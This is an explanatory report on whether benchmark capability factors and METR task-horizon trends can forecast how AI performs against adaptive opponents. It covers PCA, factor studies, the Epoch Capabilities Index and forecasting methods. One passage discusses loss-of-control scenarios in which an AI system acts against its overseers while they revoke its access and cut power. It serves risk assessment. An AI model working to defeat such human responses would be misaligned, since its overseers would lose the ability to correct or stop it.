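# Can task-horizon trends predict how well AI performs against opponents?

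## What is being predicted, and from what?

Researchers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. The problems might be a few hundred science questions or a list of bugs to repair in real software. Benchmarks cover very different skills, yet a model that does well on one usually does well on the others, so a single number per model can summarise much of its performance across many benchmarks. As that number has risen, so has the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish. An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a command line. These regularities make it tempting to forecast what models will be able to do in two years by extending the trend.

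Nearly all the evidence for such trend lines comes from fixed problems, such as maths questions, which do not get harder once a model starts to solve them. A chess opponent, a rival trader or a security team wants the model to fail and can respond to what it does. Whether a forecast built on maths and programming carries over to such contests is partly a statistical question, and a small example is enough to introduce the statistics.

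### A common factor in a table of scores

Suppose four models take three tests, each marked out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 17 | 18 | 20 |
| B | 33 | 41 | 46 | 40 |
| C | 59 | 67 | 54 | 60 |
| D | 83 | 75 | 82 | 80 |

The columns rise together. Correlation measures this on a scale from -1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means that no straight line relates them. Any two of these tests have a correlation of 0.94. Rank correlation compares only the order in which two tests rank the models. Here it is exactly 1, because every test gives the order A, B, C, D. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses rank correlation to compare real benchmarks because scores flatten out near a benchmark's ceiling, so the scores on two benchmarks seldom follow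 a straight line.

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes such a table in fewer columns. It forms weighted sums of the columns and picks the weights so that the first sum, the first principal component, accounts for as much of the variance (the spread in the scores) as possible. In this table the three weights are equal, so a model's place on the first component amounts to its average. These averages account for 96% of the variance in the twelve scores.

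A factor is a statistical dimension like this, along which many scores move together. A test's loading is how strongly its scores move with the factor. If we use the averages as the factor and correlation as the measure of loading, each test here has a loading of 0.98. The residual is the part of a score that the factor doesn't predict. Model C averages 60, so the factor predicts 60 on every test. C scores 67 in coding and 54 in science, so its residuals are +7 and -6.

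If the same four models played poker against a human professional and won 50, 20, 70 and 40 per cent of their matches, those win rates would correlate with the averages at only 0.12. Knowing that D was far ahead on the three tests would be almost no help in predicting how well it plays poker. If the win rates were instead 15, 35, 60 and 85 per cent, the averages would predict them almost perfectly. The dispute over whether task-horizon trends predict performance against opponents is about which of these two invented sets of win rates is closer to real results.

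Real benchmark tables are larger and full of gaps, but the same method works on them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to such a table and found a first component that had positive weights on every benchmark and accounted for about half the variance. This component is the general capability factor, the single dimension that accounts for more of the differences between AI models across many benchmarks than any other. The idea comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the method to AI models, and notes that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities rather than how many abilities someone has. Similarly, a set of AI models could all be bad at most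 tasks and still show a strong general factor, as long as the models that did better on some tasks tended to do better on the others.

A capability index turns the factor into one published number per model. Epoch AI compares its own, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to an IQ test. The scale is arbitrary (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), and only differences between models are meaningful. A highly specialised model, such as one that specialises in a game, can get a low score while being excellent at its speciality.

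### Reading a task horizon off a curve

The task horizon is meant to be easier to interpret than an ECI score, since a score of 150 means little to someone who doesn't know the scale. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025).

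The procedure starts with people. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks and times them. Looking up a simple fact takes about a minute; writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes; the long tasks take a working day or more. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR plots its success rate against task length. Success falls as tasks get longer, and the researchers fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the fall:

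P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%, because the exponent is zero when *t* equals *h*.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives 0.6 as roughly the average β on the original tasks. For an agent with that β and a 50% horizon of two hours, the formula predicts success on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. It predicts 80% success on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found gaps of about this size between the 50% and 80% horizons of real models.

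A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

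METR notes that the measure also requires human time to be a strong predictor of how hard a task is for AI. It usually is for programming tasks. But for questions about videos, the length of the video hardly matters, and on one benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed. Contests fit this condition badly because an hour-long chess game takes the same human time against a beginner as against a grandmaster, yet its difficulty depends almost entirely on the opponent. So there is no obvious "chess horizon" to extend into the future, and forecasting contests from task horizons requires some link between the two.

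The general factor is the natural candidate for that link. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the horizon and the ECI as closely related statistically, except that the horizon ties ability to how long tasks take humans, while the ECI gives up that tie to combine many benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. The horizon has kept growing since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the best models' horizon at about a human working week.

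### What an opponent changes

One of the eight-hour tasks in METR's original suite is to speed up a program that replays trades against past market prices. This is a fixed task, meaning that its difficulty does not change in response to what the AI does. The past prices stay the same however good the program gets. Suppose an AI instead writes a trading program to run in a live market, against a person who can watch its orders. The person notices that the program always buys after two days of falling prices, so they push the price down for two days, wait for it to buy, and sell to it. The program starts to lose money even though its code has not changed.

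Adversarial performance is how well an AI does when the result depends on an opponent who wants it to fail and can respond to its moves. A test is not adversarial just because it is scored by win rate. For example, one task in METR's suite is to train a small language model into a good chatbot. The chatbot's score is the share of comparisons it wins against two other versions of the same model. Those versions never change, so they can't respond to anything the AI does, and the task is not adversarial.

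Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that none of their tasks involves another autonomous agent. They expect that competing with one would make tasks harder, because the AI would have to predict what a complex opponent will do. Very few of the tasks can be failed through a single mistake, as a chess game can, and most environments change only when the AI acts on them. Five tasks require code that can withstand an adversary, but the AI faces no live opponent while writing it. They also found that AI succeeded less often on "messier" tasks, which resemble real work more closely, than on cleaner ones, but improved at a similar rate on both. That is mildly encouraging for extending the trend to harder conditions, but because no task included an opponent, the comparison can't show how one would affect the success rate or the pace of improvement.

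There is reason to expect an opponent to have some effect on GPT-5's success rate. Its benchmark score on two-hour tasks averages over tasks it always completes and tasks it always fails. An opponent who had worked out which were which would give it only the tasks it fails.

"Doing well against opponents" can mean three different things, and a model may manage one without the others:

- **Beating other AI models.** This is the cheapest to measure, since thousands of games can run overnight. But the rivals may share the winner's blind spots, having learned from much the same data.
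- **Beating humans who adapt.** A person who loses five games can change approach in the sixth, ask a friend, or try something no sensible player would.
- **Not being exploited.** Here the measure is how much the best-prepared opponent could take from the model, whether or not such an opponent has turned up yet.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player can be impossible to exploit and still be unlikely to win tournaments. Someone who chooses moves at random will not lose to any opponent in the long run, but also cannot take advantage of an opponent's bad habits. A player who exploits weak opponents' habits may win many tournaments, but develops habits that a patient opponent can exploit in turn.

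Contest results usually come as Elo ratings, which are strength scores fitted from wins and losses. The difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other, and a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. A rating is meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it, so one earned against other AI models doesn't show how a model would do against people. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style benchmarks out of the ECI because the index needs scores between 0 and 1, which means the index omits most contest results.

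A jailbreak is a message written to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. Resisting one involves an adversary, but it tests whether the model keeps to a rule rather than how skilfully it pursues a goal that someone is trying to block. A model could play excellent poker and still be easy to jailbreak.

### The inference in four steps

Someone who uses a task-horizon trend to forecast performance against opponents relies, usually without saying so, on this chain:

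1. Scores on different benchmarks share a general capability factor.
2. Task horizon loads on that factor.
3. Adversarial performance loads on it too.
4. These relations will also hold for future models.

Measures can load on the factor strongly or weakly. If two measures share nothing else, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for task horizon and 0.5 for some contest would give a correlation of 0.45, so the horizon would account for about 20% of the variance in contest results. If the residuals are also negatively correlated, perhaps because developers who train hardest on long programming tasks neglect games, the same loadings allow a correlation as low as 0.07. So someone can accept the first three steps and still have a poor forecast.

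The fourth step can also mislead when the data span several years. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark, and METR's horizon data run from a 2019 model to recent ones. Any two abilities that both improved over that period will correlate across it, but the correlation may not hold among models released in the same year, or after developers change what they train for.

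The chain matters most in arguments about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Kwa and colleagues list self-replication and adaptation outside human control among the dangers that make capabilities worth measuring. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 as an advance in judging the risk of catastrophic loss of control, and METR (2025) set out to extend such assessments across the industry. The horizon chart is known well beyond specialists. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

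In a real loss of control, the task would change as people responded to the AI. They would revoke its passwords, cut power to its servers, and study what it had just done to block what it did next. If adversarial performance depends on the same factor as task horizon, the trend is a fair guide to when an AI might win such a struggle. If it is a separate ability that lags behind, a date taken directly from the trend will be too early.

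## Do benchmark scores share one main factor?

The first of the four steps has the most evidence. Since 2023, researchers have looked for a general capability factor in many tables of benchmark scores, and the scores nearly always rise together. Researchers disagree about how much of the variance one factor explains, and whether the rest is noise or reflects other abilities.

### Two early studies, two answers

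*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of 29 language models, released between 2020 and early 2023, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public test suite. The tasks ranged from school maths to summarising news articles. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56.

The researchers then used factor analysis, which is similar to PCA but looks only for factors behind the variance that tests share. PCA also includes the variance unique to each test. The analysis found three factors: comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Language modelling here means only predicting text. The best sign that these are different abilities is the effect of instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Models with this training tended to score higher on the reasoning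 factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (-0.50).

Twenty-nine models is a small sample for this method, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while the next best model scored 1.04, and together they account for nearly four fifths of the factor's variance. Burnell and colleagues found three factors again with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, but they used the same 29 models.

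Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Scores on their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of mental tests in people. A statistical model with one general factor, which explained about 66% of the variance, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading fitted the scores acceptably. The model they had expected to fit, with four separate abilities under a general one, did not give an interpretable solution.

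Part of the difference comes from the tests. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU, which covers school and university subjects. Their three knowledge scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they measured nearly the same thing. Ilić and Gignac say that such similarity may have inflated the general factor. Burnell and colleagues included four tasks of pure language modelling. Instruction tuning seems to make models worse at those tasks, so they were likely to form a separate factor.

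The two studies also used different methods. Burnell and colleagues let their three factors correlate but did not put a general factor above them. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, and a general factor would produce correlations like these. Ilić and Gignac let every test load on a general factor and used the smaller factor only for what the general factor left unexplained. Two teams using these methods on the same table of scores could therefore report three abilities and a single general ability, respectively, without contradicting each other.

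Both samples also mix tiny models with huge ones. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such samples is largely a stand-in for model size, because larger models do better at almost everything. Human test-takers have no equivalent of model size, but age would have a similar effect if five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds took the same exam. Scores in every subject would correlate, and the common factor would mostly measure age.

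### From correlations to a share of the variance

Epoch AI has published rank correlations between 17 newer benchmarks (the same page also gives the number as 15), sorted into maths, coding, reasoning and "other". The median correlation is 0.73. Benchmarks correlate at 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, so models' rankings on one maths test predict their rankings in coding nearly as well as their rankings on another maths test.

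A correlation of 0.73 converts into a share of variance with a short calculation. Suppose there are *k* benchmarks, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at *r*. The total variance is then *k*. Since no benchmark differs from any other in its correlations, the first principal component weights them all equally. Its variance is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*: each benchmark contributes 1 for itself and *r* for each of the others, and the equal weights average these contributions. Dividing by the total gives

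share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of 17 benchmarks correlates at 0.73, the first component has a variance of 12.68 out of a total of 17, or about 75%. The other 16 components each account for 1.6%. The same calculation for the invented table of three tests, which correlate at 0.94, gives the 96% reported at the start of this report.

When there are few benchmarks, their number affects the first component's share of the variance. Two completely unrelated tests still give a first component with half the variance, and five give one with a fifth. With many benchmarks, the share is close to *r*.

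The formula assumes equal correlations, but in real data they are never all equal. When they vary, PCA can give more weight to the benchmarks that agree best with the rest, so the first component takes at least the share that the formula gives for the average correlation. For Burnell and colleagues' table, which has 27 tasks and an average correlation of 0.56, that minimum is 58%. One component would therefore account for more than half of the variance even in the study best known for finding three factors. Unequal correlations also spread the leftover variance unevenly. Benchmarks that agree especially well with one another form clusters, and a large enough cluster shows up as a second component.

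The inputs also differ, because the 0.73 is a median of rank correlations, while PCA normally uses ordinary correlations, which come out lower when the scores on one benchmark have flattened out near the ceiling. The correlations are also uncertain, since Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. If two benchmarks were unrelated, five models would still give a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. Different pairs use different sets of models, so the correlation matrix doesn't describe any one group.

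Some of the correlations are also higher because the models' release dates vary widely. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* gives METR's task horizon and the maths benchmark FrontierMath as examples, and adds that current models differ on them.

### The second component

When Epoch AI ran an actual PCA, the first component explained about half of the variance rather than 75%. By the formula, half corresponds to an average correlation a little under 0.5. Epoch AI used a different table, which kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and included tests of video understanding and computer use. It filled the table's many gaps with estimates from the five most similar models. Any of these choices could change the share, so neither 50% nor 75% is a fixed value.

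The weights on the first component are fairly even. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has the largest weight at 0.30, followed by Aider Polyglot (code editing) at 0.29, a set of mock competition maths problems at 0.28, and SimpleBench (trick questions that most people find easy) at 0.27. The hardest tier of FrontierMath has a weight of 0.19. These benchmarks have little in common on the surface, which is the main reason to call the component general.

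To decide how many components to take seriously, Epoch AI used parallel analysis. This means running the same PCA on tables of random numbers with the same shape and keeping only the components that are larger than the random ones. The first component passed easily and the second was borderline. The second gives its largest positive weights to benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on second component |
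|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level maths | -0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | -0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | -0.35 |

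The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". A model high in Claudiness is better at agentic work, and worse at vision and advanced maths, than expected from its general capability. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's priorities explain this pattern. That explanation is relevant to whether the common factor is one ability or many that developers improve at once.

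Task horizons come from agentic tasks, so they may partly reflect this second component, Claudiness, as well as general capability. Two models with the same ECI could then have noticeably different horizons. If Claudiness doesn't help a model against an opponent, the part of its horizon that reflects Claudiness wouldn't help predict how well it performs.

### Newer tables of scores

Two studies from 2026 used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. This avoids one problem with Epoch AI's data, which combine results from different testers.

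In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Using parallel analysis, they kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works at a command line much as in METR's tasks, has a loading of 0.83, so the factor accounts for about 70% (0.83 squared) of the variance in its scores.

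*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard. Its main analysis covers 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component explained 79% of the variance, compared with 90% in Krakauer's smaller table of 19 models and five benchmarks. Parallel analysis again kept only one factor, because the second explained much less variance than it would in random data.

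Zhu also found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variance in the models' scores on the main factor. When Zhu subtracted from each score what the release date predicted and reran the analysis, the factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, that drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop at all, but a drop is what one would expect if part of the factor is general progress over time. Kearns had made a similar correction for model size on an older leaderboard, and by Zhu's account it cut the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The benchmarks still clearly rise together after either correction, but the main factor is weaker for forecasts that compare models from the same month than the headline figures suggest.

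In the other test, Zhu held out one benchmark at a time from a group of four that resemble paid work, such as customer service and professional documents, and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The gain was statistically reliable for the linear methods, which predicted best, but with methods based on decision trees, three factors did worse than the average. The scores therefore seem to have some structure beyond the general factor, even where parallel analysis finds none, but ignoring it reduces the explained variance by only a few percentage points.

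### The case for more dimensions

The number of factors found depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu reports that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks. One of the rules behind that count keeps every factor that explains more variance than an average benchmark does. With 44 benchmarks, that threshold is only about 2% of the total variance. Parallel analysis, another counting rule, is usually stricter.

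The most ambitious attempt to go beyond one number is a Bayesian version of the ECI from late summer 2026. The ordinary index gives each model one ability and each benchmark one difficulty, and this version gives each model four abilities. Each benchmark has a loading on each of the four, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. "Bayesian" here means that the method starts from stated assumptions, called priors, and produces a range of plausible values for every ability instead of a single best estimate. The four axes it found are:

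- **Fluid intelligence**, defined mainly by abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning**, defined by chemistry and biology questions, GPQA and FrontierMath.
- **Agentic capabilities**, defined by long pieces of work such as freelance jobs and software repairs.
- **Legacy question answering**, defined by older tests that most models had nearly mastered by 2024.

The researchers added the extra axes partly to put people and AI models on the same scale. Most people find ARC-AGI easy and get GPQA questions wrong, while many models do the reverse, and no single ranking can reproduce both patterns. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version, by about 1,000 points on a logarithmic measure of predictive accuracy (standard error 33). Most of that gap remained when the researchers removed the priors about which test-takers should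 do better. But some of it probably comes from including human groups, which a single axis can't fit alongside the models, so the comparison overstates how badly one number describes the differences between AI models.

The data behind the four axes are also very sparse. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without priors, repeated runs of the method produced two different sets of axes. To get one set, the researchers had to assume that human experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The legacy axis may reflect the history of testing more than ability, because nobody has run the benchmarks that best define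 it on frontier models since mid-2024.

I expect the agentic axis to be the most durable of the four, because Epoch AI found a similar group of benchmarks in its second component, using a different method and data that included no humans.

The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they demand, have a more basic objection. They argue that factor analysis works on people because human abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling a diverse set of tests, and that neither condition holds for AI. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if models differ in it, so it misses any ability that every model of a generation has, or that every model lacks. It also misses abilities that none of the tests requires. As evidence, the team cite the differing results in the literature, where Burnell and colleagues found three factors, Ilić found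 one general factor, and Epoch AI found two components.

They instead choose the abilities in advance. They define 18, including attention, comprehension and several kinds of knowledge, and rate how much of each a task demands. One of the 18, called Volume, is roughly how long the task would take a person, so it is similar to METR's task horizon. They found Volume very predictive, but say that a single dimension explains much less than the full set.

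The objection seems right about the smaller factors, which vary with the tests and the sample. It is weaker against the first factor, which has appeared both in the small open models that Ilić and Gignac studied and in the frontier models of 2026, on tests that hardly overlap. But there is no evidence that this factor extends to kinds of test that the tables leave out, and one result gives reason to doubt it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of visual pattern puzzles from a classic intelligence test, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models is very few, but the factor seems not to cover even these ordinary fixed puzzles.

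### How many of the benchmarks contain an opponent?

None of Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks has an opponent who wants the AI to fail and can respond to its moves. The same is true of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, Haznitrama and colleagues' 10 benchmarks and Zhu's 12 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current ECI, which covers 264 models, and none of them appears to have such an opponent either.

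Several benchmarks come close enough to need a decision:

| Benchmark | What resembles an opponent | Why it doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| BALROG | Monsters attack the player in some of its video games | The monsters follow fixed rules and don't study the player |
| Chess Puzzles | The position has another side | The model looks for the best move in a set position, and nobody adapts to its play |
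| Earthborne Rangers | A card game that the player can lose | The game is cooperative, and the difficulty comes from the cards |
| Cybench | The model breaks into computer systems | No defender reacts while it works |
| Adversarial NLI | People wrote the questions to fool earlier models | The questions have not changed since |
| τ-Bench | A simulated customer replies to the model | The customer wants the task to succeed |

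A looser definition would include BALROG and perhaps Chess Puzzles, making two out of 59. BALROG is the more useful of the two here because it was also in Epoch AI's PCA, where its weight on the first component was 0.27, about the same as SimpleBench's. So models with more general capability also tend to do better in games where scripted enemies attack them. This is mild evidence that having enemies does not by itself take a task outside the factor. However, some BALROG games have no monsters, and the result does not cover enemies that learn.

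The ECI excludes Elo ratings, which partly explains why these analyses include no contests against opponents. The older studies had no such rule but don't include any either. By the ADeLe Team's argument, none of these analyses could have detected a separate ability to handle opponents, however large it was. When parallel analysis keeps one factor from ten or twelve fixed benchmarks, that is good evidence that fixed benchmarks share a main factor. To learn whether contest results load on the same factor, researchers would have to add contests to the data.

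## What has a single capability score been able to predict?

A factor that summarises existing scores is useful for forecasting only if it also predicts scores that weren't used to find it. Researchers usually test this by setting aside some results, often those of the strongest models, and predicting them from the rest. A few have also published forecasts before the results were known.

### Predicting agents from exam questions

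*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method behind much of this work. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Researchers usually fit these laws within one family, a set of models that a developer trains in the same way at different sizes. A family typically has only three to five models, and its law doesn't apply to other families, because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute.

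Ruan and colleagues assumed that all families share a few underlying abilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them. That let them pool about 100 existing models without training any. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the models' scores on simple benchmarks. The main table had 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including school maths, short programming problems and common-sense questions.
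2. Run PCA on the table. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised maths and coding, and the third programming. Together the three covered about 97%.
3. Within each family, plot the components against the logarithm of training compute. The first component rose in a nearly straight line, with an R² above 0.9. (R² is the share of the variance that a fit explains, so 1 is a perfect fit.)
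4. Fit an S-shaped curve from the components to the score on some harder task:

predicted score = h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + a), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three components, the β weights and the offset *a* depend on the task, and *h* is a ceiling that usually came out at 1. Because this last formula doesn't include compute, the method also works for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published.

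To test the curves, Ruan and colleagues fitted them on 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The targets included unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction, though for arithmetic they fitted the curves on even smaller models. Earlier research had found that such abilities appear suddenly as models grow. With many more models plotted, the jumps became smooth S-curves, and the components predicted the larger models' scores much better than training compute did. The team published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them four months later on 20 new models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

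Ruan and colleagues then tried to predict how well models work as agents. AgentBench and AgentBoard are collections of tasks that take many rounds of action, while the eight simple benchmarks consist of single questions. They held out the top 10% of models on each collection and predicted their scores from those of weaker models. The predictions were accurate, even though the held-out models scored more than 10% higher than any model used in the fit. But the top 10% consisted of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard, so the result rests on three scores. The fit also gave heavy weight to the programming test. It used a mixture of three components chosen to suit the task, and a single general score might have done worse.

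### Separating ability from size

According to Kearns, factor analysis separates ability from error but ignores model size. Observational scaling laws account for size, but they rely on PCA, which treats all of the variance in the scores as ability, including flukes and mistakes in the answer keys. Kearns combines the two approaches in a model where size influences a handful of abilities, the abilities influence the scores, and some of the variance in the scores is error.

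Kearns tested it on 4,395 open models and 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning puzzles. The test hid one part at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. It then fitted the hidden part on the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the combined model, 1.47 for PCA and 3.56 for a formula that used size alone. (These errors are in log-odds, the logarithm of a score divided by its shortfall from 100%.)

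The combined model's advantage over PCA is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of that advantage comes from one part, Temporal sequences, on which all three methods did badly. It is therefore unclear whether Kearns's refinement improves on PCA, but a model's other test scores predict how it will do on a new test much better than its size does.

Kearns also concludes that the general factor is illusory. An ordinary factor analysis gave one factor with 72% of the variance that the tests share, while the combined model gave three large factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%. However, when Kearns converted the scores to log-odds without correcting for size, the three largest factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The conversion to log-odds, rather than the correction for size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

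### Six ways to forecast a benchmark

Forecasting is harder than these tests because a model that doesn't exist yet has no scores from which to compute components. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods that avoid this problem. Each starts from training compute or release date, which forecasters can project into the future. Two methods use an S-curve to predict a benchmark score directly from that input. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to predict the score from that measure.

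The general measure is either the first principal component or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer. The models can't respond to each other, so these ratings don't measure adversarial performance.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups. Starting with the first group, they fitted each method on all the groups so far and predicted the scores of the best models in the next group. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for scores that run from 0 to 1.

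| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the first component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Using the first component as an intermediate step reduced the error of date-based forecasts by about a third. This is direct evidence that a general score helps with forecasting, although each test covered few models and some extended only two months ahead.

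The researchers used release date and Elo for their real forecasts because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. They made a low forecast for agents with simple software around the model and a high one for agents that developers had carefully tuned. The high forecast for January 2026 was 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and 66% on the hacking benchmark Cybench. They expected tuned agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026.

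The SWE-bench forecast was close. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 with a score of 80.8%, and announced Claude Mythos Preview two months later with 93.9%, according to a discussion under *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. So the forecast was about six points too high at the start of the year, less than the method's typical error in the backtest, and it reached 90% about a month too early. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, since most of their data came from before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

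The forecast for RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, was much less certain. It had agents matching human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A forecast for one benchmark can be too uncertain to plan around, even when it is based on a good general capability score.

### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

PCA works best on a table of scores with few gaps. A table that covers several years will have many gaps, because a test that challenges a 2026 model can't measure the ability of a 2023 model that fails every question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks along with the ability of the models. Their method is the basis of the ECI.

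They began with the simplest assumption they could find, that a model's score rises in proportion to its capability until the benchmark becomes too easy or too hard for it. Smoothing the corners of that line gives an S-curve:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. Solving for the part in brackets shows how the method links models that never took the same test:

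ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left side is the score in log-odds. If two models take the same benchmark, subtracting one equation from the other removes *D* and leaves α(C₁ − C₂), so their scores determine the gap in capability between them. Similarly, one model's scores on two benchmarks determine the gap in difficulty between the benchmarks. Chains of these comparisons can place an early model and a recent one on the same scale.

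Ho and colleagues fitted all the values together by least squares, using 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because adding the same number to every *C* and *D* leaves the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying every *C* and *D* by a positive number and dividing the slopes by it. The researchers set both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead fixes the capability scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

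A prediction on the public scale takes only a few lines. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For GPT-5, whose ECI is 150:

- capability minus difficulty is 150 − 145.4 = 4.6
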